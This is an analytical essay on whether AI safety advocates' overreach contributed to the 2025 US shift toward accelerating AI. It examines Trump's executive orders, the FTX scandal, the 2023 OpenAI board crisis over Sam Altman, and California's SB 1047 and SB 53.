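# Did AI Safety Advocates Cause the 2025 Turn Toward Acceleration in AI Policy?

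## What changed in AI policy, and what the charge of overreach claims

In 2025, AI policy shifted from managing the risks of advanced artificial intelligence to speeding its development, most clearly in Washington. In 2023, the US and British governments had treated those risks as a reason for oversight. Two years later, the US government spoke mainly of growth, speed and beating China, and several of its allies had moved partly in the same direction. Commentators disagree about the reason. Some blame the AI safety movement, saying its members asked for too much and made enemies of people who later gained power. Others point to Donald Trump's election in November 2024, industry money or rivalry with China.

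The AI safety movement is a loose network of researchers, nonprofits, funders and advocates who want policy to reduce catastrophic risks from advanced AI, such as engineered pandemics or the loss of human control over AI. Much of its money and many of its staff came from effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to decide how to do the most good. The essay *Effective altruism in the age of AGI* lists global health and animal welfare as EA's "classic" causes; work on AI developed alongside them. The two movements overlap but are distinct. Another essay, *The Soul of EA is in Trouble*, describes a "tidal wave" of people who once called themselves effective altruists and now identify only as working on AI safety.

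### The policies of 2023 and 2025

On 30 October 2023 President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development of AI. The order set broad safety, security and civil rights requirements, according to AI Law Wiki's *Executive Order 14179*. Days later Britain hosted an international AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The United States launched an AI Safety Institute that November, and Britain had already announced £100 million for a taskforce that became its own institute (Kraus 2025, *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety*). That year the G7 group of rich democracies also produced a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers, which covered testing for biological threats and for "self-replicating" models.

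Trump revoked Biden's AI order on 20 January 2025, the day he took office. The White House's *Executive Order 14148* (2025) rescinded 78 orders and memoranda, and the AI order is 59th on the list, between an order on Covid vaccination for federal workers and one on sanctions in the West Bank. The opening section criticises diversity programmes, open borders and "climate extremism" but does not mention AI. An order rescinding 78 items could not be expected to give a reason for each, so the omission proves little about motive. The list does show that the best-known act of the 2025 shift was also part of a broad reversal of Biden's policies.

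Three days later, the White House replaced Biden's order with *Executive Order 14179* (2025), which made it US policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". Trump gave officials 180 days to write an action plan and told them to search everything agencies had done under the old order for obstacles to the new policy. He also wanted AI systems free of "ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The OECD (2026), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich countries, describes the order as a "fundamental reorientation" away from risk management.

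On 11 February Vice President JD Vance (2025), in his *Remarks* to the AI Action Summit in Paris, the successor to Bletchley, told the delegates that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not about AI safety. He made four points:

- American AI would remain the world's "gold standard", and the United States the partner of choice for other countries.
- Excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off".
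- AI must stay free of ideological bias, and nobody should turn American AI into a tool of censorship.
- The administration would pursue a "pro-worker growth path" for the technology.

The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, welcomed the speech in *Vice President JD Vance Resets the Global AI Agenda*, crediting it with resetting the international debate. Vance criticised European digital law at length. In a passage that the newsletter From the New World reproduced the next day, he also said that those demanding the most aggressive regulation were very often companies with "an incumbent advantage". That complaint is about large firms protecting their market, and it can extend to safety advocates such as philanthropists and researchers only if one thinks they served those firms.

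On 3 June the Commerce Department renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). On 23 July the White House released *America's AI Action Plan*, organised around innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security (Ford, 2025, *White House Releases Artificial Intelligence Action Plan*). In the plan, the administration declared that the country was "in a race to achieve global dominance" in AI.

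### What officials said, what governments did and what the public thought

These three things moved at different speeds, and public opinion may not have moved toward acceleration at all. People who speak of a "vibe shift" on AI usually treat all three as a single change.

Official language changed most. Kraus points out that the word "safety" does not occur in the statement on AI that G7 leaders issued at their 2025 summit in Alberta. The leaders worried mainly about strain on power grids and missing out on the technology. At the 2024 Munich Security Conference, leading AI companies pledged to protect elections from misuse of AI. The pledge expired at the end of that year, and nobody tried to replace it at the 2025 conference. NATO included a section on misuse in its 2024 AI strategy, but in 2025 it published a plan to "win the technology adoption race".

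Some governments also changed their policies. In the first half of 2025, the European Commission withdrew a proposed directive on liability for harm from AI, and Sweden's prime minister called for a pause in the rollout of the EU's AI Act. Britain kept delaying its own AI bill. Other changes were smaller than the rhetoric suggested. After the Paris summit, the British AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and freedom of speech from its remit. Kraus accepts that one might call this largely a rebranding, though he notes that the institute had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation.

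The American renaming has divided observers in the same way. Carvao (2025), writing at Harvard's Kennedy School, saw a pivot from long-term risk mitigation to speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the institute's core mission continuing under a new name. MacKenzie works for Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI safeguards and had an interest in that continuity. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) partly supports both readings. Lutnick complained of censorship and regulation under the guise of national security, and told CAISI to resist "burdensome" foreign rules. But he also told it to make voluntary agreements with developers and to test for cybersecurity, biological and chemical weapons risks. The institute's purpose had changed, but much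 of the testing continued. The White House's AI Action Plan also included a section on federal evaluations of national security risks in the most capable models, which Bullock (2025) praised in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*.

The push for acceleration was defeated in Congress over state regulation. Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation in the "One Big Beautiful Bill", Trump's 2025 budget package, and the House passed it. Woolf's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes the revolt that followed, by senators on the left such as Bernie Sanders and by the populist broadcaster Steve Bannon, the Republican senator Josh Hawley and 17 Republican governors. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's main champion in the Senate, negotiated a five-year version with exemptions, but it collapsed after Bannon and others complained to his negotiating partner, Marsha Blackburn.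 The Senate then removed the provision by 99 votes to 1. The margin exaggerates the opposition, because everyone knew by then that the moratorium had lost. Its opponents also did not all share the safety movement's concerns. They spoke of protecting children and of states' rights, and the governors endorsed Trump's "vision of American AI dominance" in their letter against the moratorium. Still, five months after the Paris speech, a Republican Senate had refused the administration's technology allies something they badly wanted.

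Meanwhile, states kept legislating. Kraus lists 18 new California laws, a Texas statute on AI governance and a Utah law on mental health chatbots among the measures that went against the trend, but he calls such efforts "increasingly the exception".

The evidence on public opinion is thinner, but none of it points to a public demand for acceleration. In July 2024 the pseudonymous writer JWS wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum, the movement's main discussion site, that polls leaned toward regulating AI, but warned that such support is fickle. In late 2025 Mark Beall, of the AI Policy Network, told Woolf that the public was "overwhelmingly nervous about AI", and that about 70 per cent of both Republicans and Democrats were not excited about it. Beall lobbies for safeguards and was speaking loosely, so his figure is best treated as a rough estimate. If he was broadly right, officials changed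 course without voters asking them to.

### When the shift began

The phrase "vibe shift" was in use before the 2024 election, though most commentary applying it to AI policy came later. On 20 July 2024, a week after the attempt on Trump's life in Pennsylvania, JWS published "Quick thoughts on the Silicon Valley 'Vibe-Shift'" in *JWS's Quick takes*, a running thread of short posts. JWS wrote that a large section of Silicon Valley now openly supported Trump and leaned toward the accelerationists, who want AI to develop as fast as possible with little regulation and whose online wing is called e/acc. JWS also forecast that Biden's executive order was "certain for the chopping block".

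Readers disagreed about how much one could infer from this. Ryan Greenblatt replied that JWS was reading far too much into Twitter. David Mathers cited a *New York Times* report that Silicon Valley remained liberal overall. Richard Ngo sided with JWS, arguing that Twitter is a leading indicator and that a politically active Silicon Valley could reshape American politics. The forecast about the order came true, which gives Ngo some support, although the Republican platform had promised the same thing.

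Air Street Press' *Vibe shifts*, an essay from an AI investment firm, was written between Trump's election and his inauguration. It mentions the "incoming administration" and Mark Zuckerberg's gift to Trump's inaugural fund, and the podcast directory Podm8 dates the audio version to 17 January 2025. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communication researcher and persistent critic of "AI panic", also wrote after the election. Techdirt's *2024* (2024), her article, includes a paragraph on Trump's appointments under the heading "The vibe shift in Washington". She was describing the new administration, whereas JWS had described the politics of the technology industry and Air Street the cooling of the argument about extinction.

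One important change outside the United States came even earlier. In late 2023 France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for general-purpose models in the EU's AI Act, about 18 months after France had proposed extending the act to them. Kraus connects the reversal with the rise of the French start-up Mistral, whose co-founder Cédric O, a former minister, warned that the act "could kill Mistral". Yet governments were still building safety institutions a year later, when the United States announced an international network of AI safety institutes in the autumn of 2024. The turn is therefore best dated in stages. Some European governments were wavering from late 2023, part of the technology industry had turned by mid-2024, and US federal policy changed on 20 January 2025. Most of the change in international language followed in the next five months.

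### What counts as overreach

Overreach means pressing for more than one's evidence, support or authority justifies. JWS made a charge close to this in a post calling the industry's turn "somewhat, though not exclusively, an own goal of the AI Safety movement". In a later comment, JWS argued that the field's standards of evidence had been too low for the power it sought, especially if it meant to criminalise existing open models, which anyone can download and run. Other parts of the original post describe mistakes that may have been damaging but were closer to the opposite of overreach. JWS complained that advocates had cultivated officials while neglecting the public, and had hardly answered e/acc attacks.

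Weiss-Blatt gives more concrete examples of possible overreach. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, wanted strict licensing, a clampdown on open models, and civil and criminal liability for developers. The Center for AI Safety proposed banning open models trained with more than 10^23 floating-point operations (the arithmetic steps of a computation), a threshold Meta's Llama 2 had already passed. Banning a widely used model requires strong evidence of danger, and the charge of overreach has to rest on proposals of this sort. It is harder to say who overreached. Techdirt presents such proposals alongside the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike, as though they all came from one group. JWS also thought the essay containing that remark was harmful, and agreed with few of Yudkowsky's other views.

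A political defeat or a bad reputation is easy to mistake for overreach. Modest proposals often fail, so Governor Gavin Newsom's veto of SB 1047, the 2024 California bill on safety duties for developers of the largest models, does not by itself show that the bill's sponsors asked for too much. The collapse of Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange FTX disgraced a major donor to effective altruism, but his fraud was not a policy demand.

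An opponent's caricature of advocates can also be mistaken for an account of what they did. The day after Vance's speech, From the New World claimed that Bankman-Fried and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz had "almost entirely" funded the AI safety movement, and that the movement had heavily influenced Biden's AI policy. Weiss-Blatt, also a critic of the movement, estimates its funding at $1.6 billion, including about $665 million from a single cryptocurrency donation to the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group. By her figures, the two men cannot have provided almost all of the funding. A caricature may still have political effects if officials believe it, but advocates are responsible for it only to the extent that their own conduct made it credible.

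### The charge in four premises

"Caused" can mean several things here. A sole cause produces the outcome by itself. A necessary cause is one the outcome would not have happened without, even if other causes were also needed. A contributing cause makes the outcome more likely, earlier or stronger, but is not enough to produce it alone.

Few critics claim that overreach was the only cause, and JWS expressly did not. Air Street also cites several causes: safety advocates had already won much of what they wanted, the direst predictions had not come true, and companies needed revenue and good relations with the next president. It adds that proposals in the style of SB 1047 "likely made companies sit up and rethink". Kraus lists the main forces as the Trump administration, geopolitical competition, industry pressure and AI's growing record of success, and does not include advocates' conduct. The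 dispute is mainly over whether overreach contributed, and how much.

Put carefully, the charge has four premises:

1. Safety advocates overreached.
2. Their overreach created or organised opponents who would otherwise have stayed neutral or idle.
3. Those opponents shaped the policy of 2025.
4. Without the overreach, that policy would have been noticeably different.

The charge needs all four premises to be true, and each requires different evidence. Whether advocates overreached depends on what they proposed and what they could support at the time. To show that advocates made enemies, a critic has to know what those people thought beforehand, because an investor who already disliked regulation needed no provocation. Appointments, drafts and donations can show who influenced policy. The last premise, that policy would have been different if advocates had shown more restraint, is the hardest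 to establish because it is counterfactual. Trump had promised to revoke Biden's order anyway and did so as one of 78 revocations, so a critic must find some other decision that a more restrained safety movement could have changed.

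## FTX, the OpenAI board and the reputation of effective altruism

Critics who say the AI safety movement made its own enemies often cite two scandals, neither of which concerned a policy proposal. In November 2022 the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed, exposing its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, as a fraud. A year later the board of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, and lost the fight that followed. Both events damaged effective altruism's reputation, but the critics' claim depends on whether advocates made new enemies by overreaching.

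### The collapse of FTX

Bankman-Fried was EA's most famous follower, and in 2022 his FTX Future Fund made grants for research on AI risk, among other causes. He had also been a trustee of the US branch of the Centre for Effective Altruism, one of the movement's central organisations. According to Obsolete's *Is Effective Altruism Really to Blame for the OpenAI Debacle?*, early employees of his trading firm who were close to EA tried to force him out in April 2018 because of his dishonesty and reckless risk-taking. They failed, resigned together and told the Centre not to trust him, but he stayed on its board until 2019.

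The Centre's mistake was trusting a donor after others had warned against him. None of this was overreach, but the mistake could still harm the movement's policy work. Advocates were asking officials to rely on their judgement about dangers that had not yet appeared, and critics could now point out that some of them had badly misjudged a man in their own circle. *Obsolete*, which defends EA on other points, traces the failure to a habit of celebrating heroic individuals and neglecting institutions that might restrain them.

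The timing makes it hard to blame FTX for the 2025 shift. In May 2023, six months after the collapse, Altman and hundreds of researchers and public figures signed a letter warning that AI might cause human extinction. Biden issued his executive order on AI that October, and the Bletchley summit opened two days later, the same week a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried. People with EA connections still had influence in Washington. Understanding AI's *Firing Sam Altman hasn't worked out for OpenAI's board*, written during the OpenAI crisis, reports that several insiders credited scholars at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) with a big influence on the White House's thinking about AI. CSET, a Georgetown University think tank, began with a $55 million grant from Open Philanthropy, a foundation funded by Dustin Moskovitz.

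FTX may have had a slower effect by making "effective altruist" a label to avoid. Before Altman was fired, OpenAI claimed that none of its directors were effective altruists. Obsolete rejects the claim because two of them had extensive ties to the movement. When the board fired Altman, commentators already had the FTX scandal to compare it with. *OpenAI's crackup is another black eye for effective altruism* (Roberts, 2023) noted that both events involved a man named Sam and happened in November, and predicted that EA would become "even less popular than it is already".

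### The removal and return of Sam Altman

A nonprofit board controlled OpenAI. The company raised money from investors, but the board's duty was to ensure that advanced AI benefited humanity, even at the investors' expense. On 17 November 2023 OpenAI (2023) announced that Altman was leaving because he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Four directors had voted him out: Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist; Adam D'Angelo, head of the question-and-answer site Quora; the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley; and Helen Toner of CSET. They also removed Greg Brockman, the company's president, as chairman, and made Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, interim chief executive.

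The directors gave few details. By Monday, Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, had offered Altman a job, and more than 500 of about 700 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him unless the board resigned. Sutskever signed it too and said he regretted his part in the firing. On 21 November OpenAI agreed to take Altman back. Toner and McCauley left the board. D'Angelo stayed, and the former Salesforce executive Bret Taylor and the economist Lawrence Summers joined him.

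### How the technology industry read it

Many people in the industry supplied the missing explanation themselves. Vinod Khosla, who described himself as OpenAI's first venture investor, wrote in The Information that the directors' "religion" of effective altruism, and its misapplication, could have set back the benefits of AI, including free doctors for everyone and nearly free tutors for every child. Khosla had money at stake, and much of his argument did not depend on EA. He held that the best companies follow their founders and that the wrong board can damage a company, so he would probably have objected to the dismissal whatever the directors believed.

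Roberts quotes a remark by Brian Armstrong, head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, that began "If this is really some EA, decel, AI safety coup at OpenAI". "Decel" is the accelerationists' word for someone who wants to slow technology down. Armstrong said that in that case the board had destroyed $80 billion of value and investors would sue. He was reacting to a rumour about the motive and did not claim to know that it was true.

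The news site Semafor criticized the directors' competence rather than the beliefs Khosla attributed to them. In passages that Obsolete quotes, it accused EA of a "strange detachment from practical expertise" and said its followers seemed "more effective on message boards than in boardrooms". Semafor also reported that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype and a prominent backer of the movement, now questioned the merits of running companies on its philosophy.

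Semafor based its case partly on the claim that three of the six directors had deep ties to EA. That was true of Toner, who had worked at Open Philanthropy, and of McCauley, who sat on the board of a charity that supports EA projects. The evidence about D'Angelo was thin. He had worked with Moskovitz at Facebook and sat on the board of Moskovitz's company, but Obsolete found no mention of him on the Effective Altruism Forum, compared with 87 for Toner and 24 for McCauley. D'Angelo and Sutskever, two of the four directors who dismissed Altman, held senior posts at companies worth billions that they had co-founded, so inexperience among effective altruists cannot easily explain the failure. Semafor also invoked Bankman-Fried without disclosing that he had once been its largest outside investor.

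Many people without a grudge also believed that the board acted out of concern about safety. Understanding AI, which took a measured view of EA's role in policy, assumed that the directors thought they were protecting humanity from superhuman AI. The Gulf Times described a clash between commercial ambition and directors who feared that AI could wipe out humanity. The free-market Competitive Enterprise Institute's *Effective Altruism Contributed To The Fiasco At OpenAI* suggested that the "real story" might be the board's concern about AI safety.

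### Why the directors acted

Evidence that has emerged since suggests that the board fired Altman mainly because it had lost trust in him. After resigning, Toner wrote that the decision concerned the board's ability to supervise the company and that "we were not motivated by a desire to slow down OpenAI's work", as Fortune (2023) reported. In a 2024 interview on *The TED AI Show*, she said that the board had learned about the release of ChatGPT from Twitter, that Altman had not told it he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, and that he had given directors inaccurate information about the company's safety procedures.

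Toner had an obvious interest in denying that she had tried to sabotage the company, but a review for OpenAI's new board, which had different interests, reached a similar conclusion. A committee of the new board hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, the firm found that the decision to fire Sam Altman "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security" or the pace of development. It attributed the decision to a breakdown in trust and concluded that the previous board's announcement had accurately described its reasons.

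Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI #12*, reconstructs the dispute in more detail from reporting by Keach Hagey of the *Wall Street Journal*. Mowshowitz writes about AI and shares the safety movement's worries, so he is not a neutral judge, but his account relies on specific incidents:

- Altman told Sutskever that McCauley wanted Toner off the board because of an article Toner had written. McCauley had said no such thing.
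- He told the board that an internal safety panel had approved three enhancements to GPT-4. Toner found that it had approved one.
- He told Murati that the legal department had exempted another model, GPT-4 Turbo, from safety review. The company's top lawyer denied saying so.

Sworn testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI later broadly supported this account. *Sam Altman defends himself as a 'honest and trustworthy businessperson'* (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026) reports that Sutskever confirmed writing a memo to the board that described a "consistent pattern of lying", and that Toner spoke of Altman's "resistance of board oversight". Altman rejected the description. According to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026), Murati testified that Altman had sown distrust among executives, but she had wanted him to stay and had pressed the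 directors for a fuller justification. Her testimony supports the board's complaint about Altman more than its decision to remove him.

Safety was somewhat relevant, since two of the alleged falsehoods concerned safety reviews. McCauley testified that doubts about the board's oversight were growing just as the stakes for AI safety "were going to get a lot higher", The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported. A board responsible for the safe development of AI could not do its job if the chief executive misled it. Wanting truthful information to do that job is different from wanting to slow down or destroy the company, which the word "decel" implied.

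A remark by Toner and talks about merging OpenAI with Anthropic seem at first to favour the hostile reading, but both came after the vote, so they are weak evidence of why the directors dismissed Altman. During the crisis Toner said that the company's collapse could be "consistent with the mission". She later explained that she had been answering what she called intimidation tactics by an OpenAI lawyer, according to The Decoder's *The reason for firing Sam Altman was "to strengthen OpenAI"*. Anthropic was a rival founded by former OpenAI researchers. Drew reports in *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition* that, according to Sutskever's deposition, Anthropic had at first shown "excitement" about the merger. Sutskever also named Toner as the director who suggested it, which she disputes, according to the Marketing AI Institute.

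### Conduct and perceived conduct

The board's conduct was overreach in some respects but not others. It had the authority to dismiss Altman, and WilmerHale found that the directors acted within their "broad discretion". It also had evidence, though the firm thought that Altman's behaviour did not require his removal and criticised the directors for acting in haste, without a full inquiry or a chance for him to respond. The board plainly lacked support. It had not prepared employees or Microsoft, and it did not expect the decision to destabilise the company. Toner told 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in EA, that the directors had considered almost every alternative that critics later proposed, and that she stood by the main decisions.

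If the OpenAI board overreached, it did so in a dispute over the company's management. Two of the four directors had strong ties to EA, but none of them was asking for a law. The incident therefore does little to support the first premise of the charge, that safety advocates asked policymakers for too much.

An investor who believed that effective altruists had tried to wreck OpenAI in a coup had a reason to oppose them, whether or not he was right. That belief could have contributed to later hostility, but it is not evidence that advocates overreached, because the coup did not take place as described.

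Altman's side spread the story. McCauley testified that directors heard reports that Altman and Brockman were phoning employees to say there had been "an evil coup". Mowshowitz blames "Altman's allies" for presenting the dismissal as an attack by EA. Chris Lehane, a political strategist who advised Altman, is also said to have promoted this version, but this is unproven. Mowshowitz does not name him, and McCauley's testimony concerns Altman and Brockman.

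The directors made the story easier to believe by saying almost nothing for days, partly, in Mowshowitz's account, to protect Murati, who had supplied much of their information. Toner and McCauley did have ties to EA, and FTX had already given the movement a bad name. A prompt and specific explanation might have persuaded people like Armstrong, whose anger was conditional, but it would probably have done less to persuade others. Mowshowitz recounts a dinner before the dismissal at which the investor Peter Thiel told Altman that "the EAs" had taken over OpenAI and that "the safety people" would destroy it. Thiel was suspicious of effective altruists before the board crisis, so the second premise, that overreach turned neutral people into opponents, does not hold in his case. Mowshowitz even suggests that fears like Thiel's contributed to the crisis, because they led Altman to try to force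 Toner off the board, which became one of the reasons for dismissing Altman.

### Washington and Silicon Valley

The crisis hurt the directors more in some circles than in others. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, said his impression was that policy people in Washington and the press had given her a much more sympathetic hearing than the technology industry had. Toner agreed about the contrast between the industry and policy circles. She suggested that Washington has less of a "cult of the founder" and is less inclined to assume that companies are doing the right thing, and that people there have different expectations about how much anyone can disclose after a sensitive dispute. She still meets people in the city who know CSET's work but not her name.

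This is one participant's impression, given to a friendly interviewer, and the Competitive Enterprise Institute's article shows that not everyone in Washington was sympathetic. But it fits what the government did next, as the Biden administration kept building safety institutions through 2024. If the crisis had directly discredited safety advocates with federal officials, one would expect some sign of it that year.

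The crisis could still have affected policy indirectly. The people most hostile to the board were investors and founders, and some people in those circles later backed Trump or joined his administration. They could have brought a grievance into a government whose existing officials had never shared it. This would require the crisis to have changed the minds of people who later had influence, or at least made them more determined. The best-known reactions do not establish that. Thiel was already suspicious before the crisis, Armstrong spoke conditionally, and Khosla, the harshest of the three, opposed Trump in 2024.

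The crisis also changed OpenAI. Before Altman returned, Understanding AI predicted that he would emerge more powerful, and Mowshowitz argues that he did. Most of the company's strongest alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems do what people intend, later left. OpenAI stopped mentioning the gravest risks in its public statements, and in its submission on Trump's AI Action Plan it sought government help for its own interests. Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's team preparing for highly capable AI, testified that the directors who replaced the old board lacked the "same kind of safety experience". She also testified that the company told her in late 2024 that it was dissolving her team. Commercial pressure had been pushing OpenAI in this direction since the success of ChatGPT, and Campbell had watched the company turn from research toward products over several years. The failed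 attempt to fire Altman probably sped up that change by removing directors who might have resisted it.

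## The fight over California's SB 1047

Unlike the OpenAI board crisis, the fight over SB 1047 involved a policy demand, and safety advocates helped write the bill. California's legislature passed it in August 2024 after a summer of opposition from much of the technology industry, and Governor Newsom vetoed it five weeks before Trump's election. The episode is the best test of whether advocates made enemies by asking for too much.

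### What the bill required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it with Encode Justice, a youth group, and Economic Security Project Action, a progressive nonprofit. The final text (California Legislature, *Senate Bill No. 1047*, 2024) covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Companies that fine-tuned such a model, or trained it further on new data, became responsible for the result only if they used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million.

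Wiener's target was "critical harm". The term covered mass casualties from chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It also covered cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and serious crimes by an AI acting with little supervision, if they caused mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage. Developers of covered models would have had to:

- secure the model against theft and misuse, and be able to shut it down promptly, before they began training it
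- write and follow a safety protocol, and publish a redacted copy
- keep a model off the market if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- report safety incidents to the state's Attorney General, who could sue for violations.

Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* gives a 72-hour deadline for incident reports. It puts the fine for a first violation that led to harm at 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used in training, and the fine for later ones at 30 per cent. The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, made operators of large computing clusters vet their customers, set up a Board of Frontier Models, and begun planning for CalCompute, a public computing cluster.

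### Amendments, votes and veto

The legislature amended the bill ten times, according to *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* on the bill-tracking site FastDemocracy. The Senate first passed it in May, 32 to 1. In August Wiener accepted changes that critics had sought, including some from Anthropic, as Crouse (2024) reported in *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic*. The amended bill required developers to take "reasonable care" rather than give "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe. Wiener also dropped perjury charges for false safety statements and a planned state regulator, leaving the smaller board.

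The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 votes to 16 on 28 August, with 15 members not voting, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day by 30 to 9. The roll call in the California State Assembly's *Assembly Daily Journal* (2024) shows that two Republicans voted for the bill and seven Democrats voted against it. One of the Republicans, Devon Mathis, told colleagues that "you have to put guardrails" on developers, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI safety bill passes California Legislature* (2024).

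Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), he objected mainly that the bill regulated models by their size and cost instead of the danger they posed. He wrote that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the public could gain a false sense of security, while large models would face strict standards even for basic functions. He wanted rules based on "empirical evidence and science". But he rejected the view that there was no problem to solve, and he agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

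The blogger Scott Alexander, who supported the bill and collected an account of the campaign from anonymous allies, thought these reasons were insincere, because opponents had worried that the bill might reach small companies and he knew of nobody who wanted it to cover more of them. He suspected, without direct evidence, that Newsom was doing a favor for wealthy supporters, especially the investor Ron Conway, who had helped him survive a recall vote in 2021. Newsom did not turn against AI regulation in general, since by his own count he signed 17 other AI bills from the same session.

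### Did the bill ask for too much?

Dean Ball, a policy writer who later helped draft Trump's AI Action Plan, made the best case that it did. In *What Comes After SB 1047?*, published the day after the veto, he called the bill "sweeping", although its supporters often described it as light-touch. It combined new liability rules, customer checks at data centres, an auditing industry, whistleblower protections and public computing, but only the liability rules received much public debate. Ball wanted advocates to split it up and argue separately for audits, whistleblower protections or transparency. He believed serious work on any one of these would produce something sensible.

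Alexander's account partly supports Ball. CalCompute came from Economic Security Project Action, which wanted the benefits of AI to be widely shared, and it entered the bill through a bargain between the sponsors. Such bargains are a normal way to build a coalition, but this one made the bill longer and harder to defend as a narrow safety measure.

During the fight, Ball also objected to how the bill was drafted. Senator Chuck Schumer had invited more than 150 people with differing views to a series of forums on AI in Washington, while Wiener, Ball argued, had relied on the Center for AI Safety, which drafted the bill "in all but name". The centre was openly a co-sponsor, however, and although advocates influenced the text, they had no power to enact it. The legislature put the bill through committee hearings in both houses.

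Supporters replied that they had already compromised. Alexander pointed out that they had weakened the bill considerably and that the largest companies had ignored the concessions. He challenged Ball to name opponents who would have accepted a slightly weaker version. Anthropic did move from criticism to qualified support after the August changes, but OpenAI, Google and Meta remained opposed. In a poll with neutral wording agreed on by people from both sides, Californians favoured the bill by 62 per cent to 25.

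Some of the opposition rested on false claims. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024), published two days before the veto, lists four parts of the bill that opponents misdescribed: how certain of safety a developer had to be, what counted as perjury, how far the "kill switch" reached and which developers the bill covered. The final text supports Brookings on the kill switch, because it would have required developers to be able to shut down only the copies they controlled. A company that published a model would not have had to disable copies on other people's computers. Li Fei-Fei, a prominent AI scientist at Stanford, had warned that the provision would devastate open-source development. Critics' objections about perjury and the standard of certainty had more merit against earlier drafts, which Wiener changed partly in response.

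Experts disagreed about the evidence of danger. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's June analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), opens with a letter in which current and former employees of leading AI companies warn of risks up to human extinction. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, backed the bill, while Fei-Fei Li, Andrew Ng and Yann LeCun opposed it. *A Heated California Debate Offers Lessons for AI Safety Governance* (Kohler and Klaus, 2024) also notes how far the fight exposed divisions among AI experts. Advocates could not point to a past catastrophe, so Newsom's demand for empirical evidence was hard for them to meet. But the bill mostly required developers to look for evidence of danger and act on what they found, which takes less proof to justify than a ban.

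SB 1047 offers only modest support for the first premise, that advocates overreached. Its drafters tried to do too much in one bill and misjudged the governor, but the bill had public and legislative support. Its main safety duties would have fallen on companies that spent more than $100 million training a model or more than $10 million fine-tuning one. Alexander adds that when Newsom vetoed it, shares in Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet and Microsoft rose by about half a per cent on average, the same as the wider market. Prediction markets had given the bill a one-in-three chance of becoming law, so if investors had expected it to cripple those companies, their shares should have risen more. Share prices of large firms are weaker evidence of possible harm to start-ups and open-source developers, who complained the most.

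### A narrower bill in 2025

Wiener then introduced SB 53, which Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047. The new law requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. It keeps SB 1047's plan for CalCompute but drops the requirements for independent audits and a shutdown capability, as well as the ban on releasing dangerous models. It caps fines at $1 million per violation.

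SB 53 met less resistance. Anthropic endorsed it before the final vote, and although OpenAI, Meta and industry groups lobbied for changes or against the bill, they did not mount a public campaign comparable to the one in 2024. This is close to what Ball had predicted for a bill limited to transparency. But more had changed than the text. After the veto, Newsom had asked a group of experts, including Li, to advise on regulating the most capable models, and Wiener based SB 53 on their report. The leading companies had also begun publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, so the law required them to change less.

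The comparison suggests that a narrower bill might have become law in 2024. It is much weaker evidence that such a bill would have changed policy in Washington. Before Newsom signed SB 53, Republicans in Congress had already tried to block state AI laws of almost every kind, including many unrelated to catastrophic risk.

### Did advocates organise their own opposition?

Even a reasonable bill can provoke organised opposition. In a Techdirt article, Weiss-Blatt says that SB 1047's liability provisions caught academics and start-up founders off guard and led to a coalition against the bill. It is one of her two cautionary tales about a cycle in which campaigners frighten the public, use the fear to demand strict rules, and then lose support once lawmakers see the costs. The other is the EU's AI Act, whose lead author, Gabriele Mazzini, later said that the regulatory bar had perhaps been set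 too high.

Brian Chau, a writer who opposed the bill, goes further, claiming that within six months of its introduction "a wave of legislators and regulators changed their minds" and grew more optimistic about AI. Votes in the state Senate show a smaller change. Support fell only from 32 votes in May to 30 in August, though opposition grew from one to nine even after Wiener had softened the bill. Several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, Zoe Lofgren and Ro Khanna, came out against the bill, but Chau does not show that they had ever favoured anything like it, so they may have been stating an opinion for the first time.

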